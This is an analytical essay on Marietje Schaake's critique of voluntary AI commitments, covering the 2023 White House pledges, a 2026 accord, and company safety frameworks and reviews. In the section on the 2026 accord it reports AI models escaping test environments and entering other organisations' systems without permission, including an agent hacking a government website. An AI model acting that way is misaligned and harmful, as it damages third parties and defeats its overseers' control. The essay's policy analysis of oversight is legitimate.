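# Marietje Schaake's critique of voluntary commitments and AI industry self-regulation

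## Who Marietje Schaake is and why she distrusts rules made by companies

Marietje Schaake is a Dutch writer on technology policy and a former member of the European Parliament. She argues that AI companies' promises about their own conduct cannot replace law, because a company has too much at stake to write its own rules and outsiders cannot check whether it follows them. She has argued this since the spring of 2023, when the heads of several AI companies began asking governments to regulate them.

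Schaake sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 for Democrats 66, a centrist liberal party. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Marietje Schaake on Unchecked AI as a Threat to Democracy* (August 2023), she recalled that technology was "a very marginal subject" when she arrived. She then moved to Stanford University as international policy director of its Cyber Policy Center. The center's page *Marietje Schaake* lists her as a non-resident fellow, a columnist for the Financial Times and a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

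She also takes part in the disputes she writes about, and has helped write the kind of rules she recommends. In June 2023, when she published her best-known column on AI companies, she was a special adviser to Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) lists her as chair of one of the working groups that drafted the Code. Makers of general-purpose AI models may sign the Code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's 2024 AI Act.

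Four terms are needed to follow Schaake's argument. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about its conduct that no law requires and that carries no penalty of its own if broken. Under self-regulation, companies write the rules for their own conduct and judge whether they have kept them. Independent oversight means checking by a body that the company does not pay, appoint or direct, and that has access to information and the power to impose consequences. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the industry they exist to restrain. Capture can happen even with a law in place, so passing one does not by itself resolve Schaake's concern.

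### The thesis of *The Tech Coup*

Her distrust of company rules is part of a larger argument in *The Tech Coup* (2024) that technology firms have taken over functions of the state without the checks that bind a state. In a Stanford HAI interview about the book, also titled *The Tech Coup* (2024), she gave examples from spying and war. NSO Group sells Pegasus, software that breaks into phones, so anyone with enough money can buy a capability that only intelligence services once had. Security firms attack hackers across borders on behalf of clients. Elon Musk decided who in Ukraine should have access to his Starlink internet service. In each case, a private firm made a decision that voters would expect a government to make and answer for.

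Schaake does not object to private firms building the technology. In a 2025 interview that FARSIGHT published as *The Tech Coup*, she said that companies make life-saving medicines too, "but not without any guardrails".

On the podcast Computer Says Maybe in 2025, Schaake described a spiral in which governments lose power to companies. A government hires a company to run some task. The expertise moves to the company, which also comes to own much of the information, and when the next technology arrives the government knows too little to do anything except hire again. As an example of how far public competence has declined, she cited the Dutch tax authority, which planned to overhaul its computer system in six years and missed the deadline. In the meantime, the Dutch parliament can pass a new tax law, but it should not expect the authority to be able to carry it out.

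The word "coup" doesn't quite fit that account, in which governments mostly gave power away rather than having it taken from them. Schaake says her criticism of the leaders who let this happen is "at least as strong" as her criticism of the companies. Restraining the companies would be enough if they had simply seized power, but governments that let their own competence decline may be unable to enforce even the strict laws they pass.

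In an interview with Albergotti (2024), *Former European Parliament member and tech critic talks AI*, Schaake called a government that asks companies what to do next "an illustration of the tech coup". She had seen much the same thing in Washington the year before.

### The column of June 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the country needed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. Senators asked him to name people who might lead such an agency. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, echoed Altman a few days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Schaake responded in June with a Financial Times column, which Today in the Markets reposted as *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation*.

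Schaake's first argument is that companies have an interest in the rules they write. She imagines the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that finance is too complex for lawmakers to understand, so banks should decide for themselves how to prevent money laundering, detect fraud and set the ratio of ready cash to loans. Congress would laugh him out of the room, she writes, and voters would remind him of the global financial crisis. She draws the same lesson from tobacco and oil, and concludes that companies are "neither independent nor capable of creating countervailing powers to their own".

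That sentence concerns structure as well as motive. A check works only if it can act against the thing it checks, and a company can usually overrule or replace a body it sets up itself. OpenAI gave an example five months later, when its board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. Schaake opened her December column, which Today in the Markets reposted as *The route to AI regulation is fraught*, with that episode. She warned that if governments left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to their own devices, nobody independent would scrutinise their safety problems.

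The banker is a poor comparison for Altman, though, because the banker wants Congress to leave him alone, whereas Altman had asked for an agency with the power to stop him. Schaake's case against Altman has to rest on regulatory capture. A company that helps to design a licence can shape it to suit itself, and one that suggests the regulator's leaders can hope for a friendly regulator. Amba Kak, a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, interprets the executives' behaviour similarly in the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Go on Charm Offensive to Avert Public Backlash*. She says public fear of AI has made it untenable for them to oppose every rule, and the next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat".

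Schaake points to Altman's conduct as evidence that he did not mean his call for regulation. Within days of his testimony, he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over its planned rules. In an October 2025 podcast, *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (Radsch and Schaake, 2025), she said that he had once asked for regulation and was now "so happy" with the Trump administration's deregulation. This does not prove he was insincere. A chief executive may sincerely want one kind of law and dislike another, and Schaake herself had complained in the Rockefeller Foundation piece that the word "regulation" means essentially nothing until somebody makes it specific. But her complaint also gives reason to doubt Altman, because a company can call for regulation in general terms without giving up anything or committing to any particular rule.

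### How far the comparison with banks holds

Banks had supervisors before the financial crisis, so the crisis is evidence against weak oversight as well as self-regulation. A deeper problem with comparing AI to banking is that there is no agreed measurement outsiders could use to judge whether an AI model is safe enough to release. Rules about a bank's cash and loans use a ratio, which a supervisor can calculate from the bank's books.

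In *Can We Govern AI?* (2023), a Center for Humane Technology podcast from two months before the column, Schaake argued that complexity is no excuse for not regulating AI, since governments manage to regulate chemicals, food and finance. But she also said that AI differs from these because companies hold the data and the product keeps changing through updates and personalisation, so an inspector might approve something that no longer exists a month later. Engineers at AI companies have told her that even they struggle to understand how their products work.

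The comparison with banks supports her view of who should decide the rules, but it does little to show what the rules should say. Like a bank, an AI company has a conflict of interest whether or not regulators have a good measure to hold it to. But the lack of a measure is dangerous for her own side, because legislators without a test will probably borrow the one the companies already use, which can quickly lead to regulatory capture.

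The computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) proposes a way around this problem in a Fortune commentary. He argues that regulation should rest on continuous evaluation of what AI systems do in practice, and give less weight to their intrinsic capability or to what developers imagine they could do. A regulator could start this before settling what counts as safe for release. The approach suits harms like discrimination in hiring, which leave evidence and which a court can remedy afterwards, but it suits catastrophes much less well. Schaake leans towards an earlier check. In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, where she also likened the largest technology firms to banks that are too big to fail, she suggested that society may need to look more closely at a technology before it enters the market. The lack of a safety test would matter most for this kind of inspection.

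### Whether governments know enough

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. Schaake's June column reports his view that only companies are equipped to develop guardrails for AI, because governments lack the expertise. *The Tech Coup*, a review of her book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, recalls two incidents that support his point about expertise. In 2006, Senator Ted Stevens described the internet as "a series of tubes", and in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg explained to Senator Orrin Hatch that social media platforms make their money by selling advertisements.

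Schaake replies that lawmakers aren't experts in farming, fighting crime or prescribing medication either, yet they regulate all of those. She is right about lawmakers, but her reply leaves out the expertise that other parts of the state need. A parliament that regulates medicines can rely on an agency staffed by pharmacologists and on clinical trials whose basic design the profession settled long ago. Many of the people with comparable knowledge of AI work for the companies. She conceded some of this in conversation with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting the Tech Coup*, where she said that the EU was setting up an office to apply its AI rules and that finding people with the right skills, and paying them enough, was "a bit of a rocky road".

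Her argument about secrecy is stronger. She writes that Schmidt has unintentionally pointed to the real obstacle, the companies' monopoly on information about their own systems. Hiring experts does little to help a regulator if those experts can't examine the systems they are supposed to judge. If governments are ignorant because companies keep secrets, their ignorance is a strange reason to let the companies write the rules.

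She has since added an explanation for this ignorance. The idea that governments are incapable "has been very helpful for Silicon Valley", she said on Computer Says Maybe, and officials who hear it for long enough lose the confidence to build anything themselves. She and Schmidt both think that governments know too little about technology, but while he accepts this and works around it, she wants to repair the damage, partly by giving parliaments their own technical experts.

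In 2026 the Hudson Institute described how the Trump administration had restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and how OpenAI had accepted a government-supervised rollout of GPT-5.6. These events show that a government can step in between a model and its users when it wants to. They don't settle the dispute, because Schmidt doubts officials' knowledge rather than their authority, and officials can hold back a model for good or bad reasons.

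### The warnings of extinction

Shortly before the June column, Altman and other AI executives signed a letter that compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear war, whereas cigarette makers had spent decades denying that their product killed people. Schaake finds such warnings "disorienting" when they come from "the very people who could stop pushing their products into society". She writes that the signers sound powerless even though they could slow down or pause, and that virtually none of them had changed their behaviour.

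As a test of sincerity this is fair, but I would not call it decisive.

A company that stops building AI because it thinks the technology is dangerous may only let a less worried rival take the lead. An executive in that position could reasonably keep building while asking for a rule that binds everyone. An executive who never meant to stop could conveniently give the same explanation, and the two look alike from outside. Schaake's larger argument hardly depends on which is true, because a voluntary promise to slow down is worth little if competition keeps even frightened executives from doing so.

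She also repeats critics' complaint that attention to a future catastrophe overshadows work against the discrimination and bias people suffer today, but she offers no evidence for it in the column. A year later she sounded fairly pleased with the debate, telling Hendrix that she had "hardly ever seen a tech topic" whose risks and harms people discussed so prominently from the start.

Schaake told the Rockefeller Foundation that she was not in the "existential risk" school, though she saw a lot of reason for concern. In Willemse (2023), *AI bedreigt de democratie* ("AI threatens democracy"), an interview for the Dutch magazine *Maarten!*, she again placed herself outside the alarmist school. She was troubled that alarming claims, some of them from serious people, are very hard for anyone independent to verify. This position is closer to agnosticism than to disbelief, and it is connected to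 her complaint about secret information.

Her emphasis has shifted since. In the 2025 interview with FARSIGHT, she called for rules on short-term risks such as discrimination and also on "long-term risks like breakaway AI systems". She said few people dispute the risk and cited the executives' talk of the end of humanity as support, although in 2023 she had suspected that such talk was a way to steer the debate. Her work on the Code of Practice may partly explain this shift. ACT (2024), a response to the EU's consultation on the Code, lists her working group's subject as "Governance risk mitigation for systemic risk". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about catastrophic risk, chaired a parallel group. There is no sign of a further shift in 2026. The published summary of Klonick, Frazier and Schaake (2026), a 1 May episode of the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, describes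 a discussion of companies taking over democratic functions and the "rule of code" replacing the rule of law, and does not mention extinction.

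## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

The month after Schaake's June 2023 column, the White House announced the kind of arrangement she distrusts. On 21 July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments on the safety and security of their AI systems and on earning public trust, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists the eight that joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

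### What the companies promised in 2023

The companies made eight commitments. They would red-team their models before release, attacking them to find dangerous weaknesses, with help from outside experts. They would share information about risks with governments and with each other. They would guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-made sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. They would also research the risks to society and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

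The July version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so it excluded every product the seven companies were selling. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

The pledges set no deadlines, assigned nobody to check compliance and attached no penalty to a breach. An Associated Press report carried by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), said some of the commitments called for third-party oversight. This overstated the commitments, because the companies had promised only to draw on independent experts, whom they would choose themselves. *Take no comfort in Big Tech's commitment to responsible AI* (2023), a commentary in the Portland Press Herald, pointed out that the online document had no letterhead, signature or date.

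Schaake's objection applies to promises of this kind in general. She was a guest on the podcast Future Hindsight (2024) in January 2024, and the show's summary of the episode describes companies' voluntary commitments as "often not powerful or enforceable enough to change behavior". The wording is the show's, and it doesn't mention any particular pledge. It also doesn't separate enforceability from effect on behaviour, although a company may change its behaviour to keep a promise that nobody can enforce.

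In a March interview with Project Syndicate, Schaake (2024) stressed the role of the United Nations and complained that technology policy too often leaves out people in the Global South. Participation in the July 2023 pledges was much narrower, as seven American companies made promises to their own government.

### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check of the pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests based on the pledges' wording and applied the tests to all 16 companies. A company earned a point on a test if its own public documents showed it had done what it promised. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports and stopped collecting documents at the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 combinations of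 company and test and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, and Apple had the lowest score, 13%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Inflection was among the first to sign but scored only 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI.

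Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signers scored higher because their ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Large AI companies with safety teams would probably have scored well even without the pledge. The scores don't show which actions a company took because of the pledge, so the researchers want companies to report what they changed.

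Scores also varied widely between commitments. Watermarking scored highest, at 92%, although many companies earned those points because they make no audio or image models. Among the eight that do, the average was 84%. Every company described its models' capabilities, as companies selling a product would be expected to do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company met the promise to help citizens understand the technology.

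A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public proof that a company had kept a commitment, and seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish any. The average of 53% therefore does not mean that the companies broke 47% of their promises. For some promises, though, a lack of public proof is good evidence that a company broke them. A company that offers outsiders a reward for finding flaws has to publicize it, and eight of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment.

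The scoring was lenient elsewhere. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

### One promise in detail

Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets no points in their text and full marks in their table. Both figures are lower than the average for any other commitment.

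The promise had three parts that the researchers could test: a company would give access to the weights only to people whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". Outsiders can check whether a company has published a description of these measures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each published enough for two of the three points. But a description does not show that the measures work, and the pledge sets no standard for what counts as appropriate.

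Suppose a company lets 500 engineers copy its best model when only 50 need to. It has broken its promise, but it keeps the list of who has access secret. If an employee leaked the list, the company could reply that all 500 needed access, and nobody has the authority under the pledge to overrule it. Even if the company admitted the breach, the pledge includes no fine and no way to order a fix. The company might get some bad publicity, but it could still call itself a signer.

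Companies have a legitimate reason for secrecy here, because a full account of their defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they note that at least one company met each of the three tests, so the others could probably disclose more than they do. An inspector bound by confidentiality could also examine the defences without publishing them. Schaake has this sort of independent oversight in mind, and the need for secrecy strengthens the case for it, since the public cannot check the defences itself.

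### The accord of September 2026

By 2026, testing had itself become a source of danger. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. In one, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website, according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026).

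In 2023 several of these companies had promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, including hacking. The promise listed risks to look for but set no conditions for containing a model during a test. A company could therefore break into someone else's computers while carrying out the testing it had promised.

The companies deserve some credit for disclosing these incidents, but the public learned about OpenAI's internal warnings from the press. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was hacked months later, which set off the latest push for safety measures. This supports Schaake's complaint about secret information, because a company that reports an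 accident still decides how much to reveal about its causes.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) Companies that build and release the most capable models should, under its four points:

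1. run internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including controls against unintended hacking;
2. have an internal team check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

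Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He announced no means of enforcing the accord. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Schaake has made no known public comment on the accord. But Trump told reporters that it would be very hard for somebody to come and get into these models because "they're very complex", the same excuse she had attributed to an imaginary banker three years earlier.

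The four points originally had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the White House published some on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee. The dates are also voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

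| | 2023 pledges | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Seven companies, then eight more, then Apple | Six companies, without Amazon or Microsoft |
| Testing | Red-teaming before release | Monitoring during training and after release |
| Outside check | Experts help with red-teaming | An auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Role of the board | None specified | An independent committee oversees the controls |
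| Sharing information | With governments and other companies | Regular meetings of the signers to set standards |
| Model weights | Limited access and secure storage | Not among the four points |
| Watermarking | For AI-made sound and images | Not among the four points |
| Public reporting | Abilities, limits and risks of models | Not among the four points |
| Deadlines | None | None at first; December and January dates added later |
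| Enforcer | None | None |

The auditor is an improvement on the 2023 pledges. In 2023 outside experts could help look for flaws in a model, but nobody had to judge whether the company's safety arrangements worked as a whole. The accord also covers models still in training, which matters when a model can do damage before its release.

But the companies promised the public less in 2026. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. The auditor's findings will go to the board, and the public will learn of them only if the company chooses to publish them. Anyone repeating the 2025 study for the new accord could easily find less public material, although the companies' internal arrangements might be better.

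The company also picks and pays the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article about what its headline calls a "giant loophole" in the deal, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is a good one, though she runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in strict rules about who may do the work. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but the law requires those audits, accounting standards set what the auditor must look for, and a regulator can punish an auditor who ignores problems. None of this applies to AI auditors under the accord, and a company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can hire another.

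### The case for pledges

Supporters of the 2023 commitments knew that they were weak. Nonnecke (2023) wrote in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* that "it's easy to criticize" them as too weak, too vague and too late. The argument in their favour was mostly about speed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that welcomed the commitments, said in *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023) that governments can create and refine such commitments much faster than laws.

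Voluntary commitments have moved faster than legislation. The White House secured promises from seven companies about two months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and it revised their scope within another two months. In 2026 it took about nine weeks to add dates to the accord. Congress has still not agreed on a general law for these companies. Duball notes that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said after the accord that technological advances had helped make an earlier House report on AI obsolete. His remark fairly illustrates how slowly laws are made, but it is also a convenient argument for opponents of legislation, since AI will keep advancing and any proposal can go out of date.

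Companies can make voluntary pledges quickly, but seventeen months after the first ones signed, the average signer could document only about half of what it had promised.

Pledges could also help lawmakers by showing which rules are practical before Congress makes them compulsory. The 2023 signers said they would keep their commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called the pledges a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, thought them a better starting point than people might expect and added that stronger measures would soon be necessary.

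At the federal level, the 2023 pledges have so far led mainly to a second set in 2026. President Biden issued an executive order on AI with some compulsory requirements, but the government later rescinded it, while the 2023 pledges remained in place. The 2026 signers conceded that it may eventually make sense to turn their measures into law, but Trump opposes federal legislation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the 2026 accord "a start", which is also how people described the 2023 pledges.

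Congress might have been just as divided without the pledges, so this doesn't prove that pledges delay laws. But Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action, and the 2026 accord came when both lawmakers and the public were pressing for regulation. Not all supporters of pledges want them to lead to laws. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves important questions open. A supporter of self-regulation could therefore see another round of promises in place of a law as a success, while Scharre would see it as a failure.

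The Federal Trade Commission might enforce the pledges, which is the best answer to the complaint that nobody does. The Commission protects American consumers and can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells the public that it does something and does not do it, the Commission can treat the statement as deception without waiting for a law on AI. Schaake would probably welcome this approach, since she argued in GZERO Media's *AI regulation means adapting old laws for new tech* that governing AI partly means enforcing existing laws in new contexts.

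A deception case requires a statement specific enough to be false, and most of the 2023 pledges are too vague. It would be very hard to prove that a company had not been "advancing privacy". A promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is much easier to check, so the new dates may matter more in law than the moral language of September. A company might still argue that the White House published the deadlines and that the company never advertised them to its customers. A first deception case usually results in an order to stop, followed by fines if the company disobeys.

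The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating OpenAI, one of the signers, when the White House announced the first pledges on 21 July 2023. News had broken eight days earlier that the Commission had demanded documents from the company about how it protected personal data and whether false statements by ChatGPT had harmed people's reputations. Because the inquiry began before the pledges, it is not evidence that the Commission will punish a company for breaking them.

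The Commission can compel an AI company to hand over information, which neither set of pledges allows anyone to do. It can also demand testimony, and if a company refuses, it can ask a court to order compliance. Congress gave it these powers by statute. If the Commission ever enforces a pledge, the penalty for breaking it will come from the law.

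## Safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves

In the White House pledges of 2023, companies promised to test their models but did not say what they would do if a test went badly. Some said more in their safety frameworks, documents stating which dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what they will do if they find them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for such abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the large American developers promised world leaders that they would follow their frameworks, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

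Schaake is not known to have commented on any particular framework, but she objects in general that companies are "neither independent" nor able to restrain themselves. Frameworks are a fair test of her view because they are more specific than the pledges and some have included a promise to stop.

### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Anthropic's rules on biological weapons show how the steps fit together. The company first sets a threshold, which a model crosses if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon. Version 2.2 of the company's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), required staff to show that a new model fell well short of the threshold. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

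Crossing the threshold triggered safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They included filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary substitutes that gave the same assurance. If it could not, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would not train a model of equal or greater ability until its security was good enough.

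Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but it has struggled to test how dangerous its models are. When it announced the next major version of its framework, Anthropic (2026) said that its models pass most of the quick biology tests. It said it can therefore no longer argue that the risk is low, but that passing the tests does not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The lack of an agreed measure of risk, which weakens Schaake's comparison of AI companies with banks, is a problem for the companies too.

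OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. When OpenAI rewrote the document, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also ties safeguards to thresholds, which Google DeepMind calls Critical Capability Levels.

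### Who decides

All three companies set their own thresholds. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, staff draft the assessment of a model's risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The same two people propose changes to the policy. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to choose some of its directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

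At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own staff makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and a committee of the board can review the decision. Changes to the company's safety framework go through the same process. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, finds the governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", so the company decides when to involve them unless a law requires it.

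A board or trust can restrain a chief executive if it has the power to refuse and is willing to use it. Anthropic's trust gained some power in April 2026, when the company let it demand an outside review of a risk report and veto the choice of reviewer. The board and the trust must also approve any report that justifies going ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Ordinarily, though, the two officers decide and then inform both bodies. The trust can only advise on changes to the framework.

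A company that writes its own safety rules and judges its own compliance can relax a rule after breaking it. In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways in which it had fallen short of its framework. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and in other tests it had not used some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The lapses were small and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily, but it responded to the late tests partly by extending the deadline to six months.

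### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 2.2 called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe, unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The company wrote that "we will pause training" if a model in training became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security and that security was not in place.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0. The framework now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are in the second group, and the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

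In the current text, Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is handling the danger well, and it would then wait until its own safeguards were as good. Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless rival, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. The company says it may pause in other cases and would strongly consider it, but it does not have to.

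Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others carried on, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says that its thresholds proved too ambiguous to persuade others to act, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. As an example of the last problem, it cites a RAND report's statement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

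The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The 2023 version limited this exception to an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic broadened it a year later. Similarly, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

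Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but on balance they came to support it. They argue that it is better for a company to say so if it expects to break a promise, and that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They also value the new risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

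The harshest criticism came in November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, says that the company "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The text does not mention the pause, but Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people have signed the statement, but Schaake's name was not on the published list.

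"Weakened" is a fair description, at least of what Anthropic promises to do about future models, though the company kept its existing safeguards. "Quietly" doesn't fit the February change, since Anthropic published a long explanation the same day. The signers also disagree about what a safe company would do. They include the heads of campaigns to pause AI and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for arguing that AI development should go faster, so their signatures are poor evidence of support for the old promise in particular.

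Anthropic's explanation comes close to Schaake's argument. The company says that a voluntary promise to stop could not withstand competition, and that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety case is good enough. It has since proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous models, with fines tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Schaake's critics could reply that a company may slow down without any promise. By September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). However, the companies decided for themselves when to slow down, and they can end the slowdown when they choose.

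### Outside review by invitation

Anthropic has let METR examine its risk reports, which goes further than the 2023 pledges did. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but removed nothing, and METR says the company's comments did not change the review's conclusions.

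The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version.

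An invited reviewer can therefore publish unwelcome conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, and it shows that self-regulation can expose a company to criticism. But Jurkovic and colleagues could not inspect what the report left out or order the company to fix its monitoring. The veto is a problem even though Anthropic did not use it, because the public sees only the reviews that a company allows.

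METR had more access for its next review and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic repeatedly changed its thresholds for AI that automates AI research. In version 2.2 of its framework, the lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached this level, but admitted that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of progress. It revised the definition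 of the higher threshold in April and again in July. There may have been a good reason for each change, since the capability is hard to define, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change improved the definition or just made it more convenient for the company.

The definition also affects when an outside review is required. Anthropic must commission one only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. People inside Anthropic's structure decide whether these conditions are met, although the trust can ask for a review at any time.

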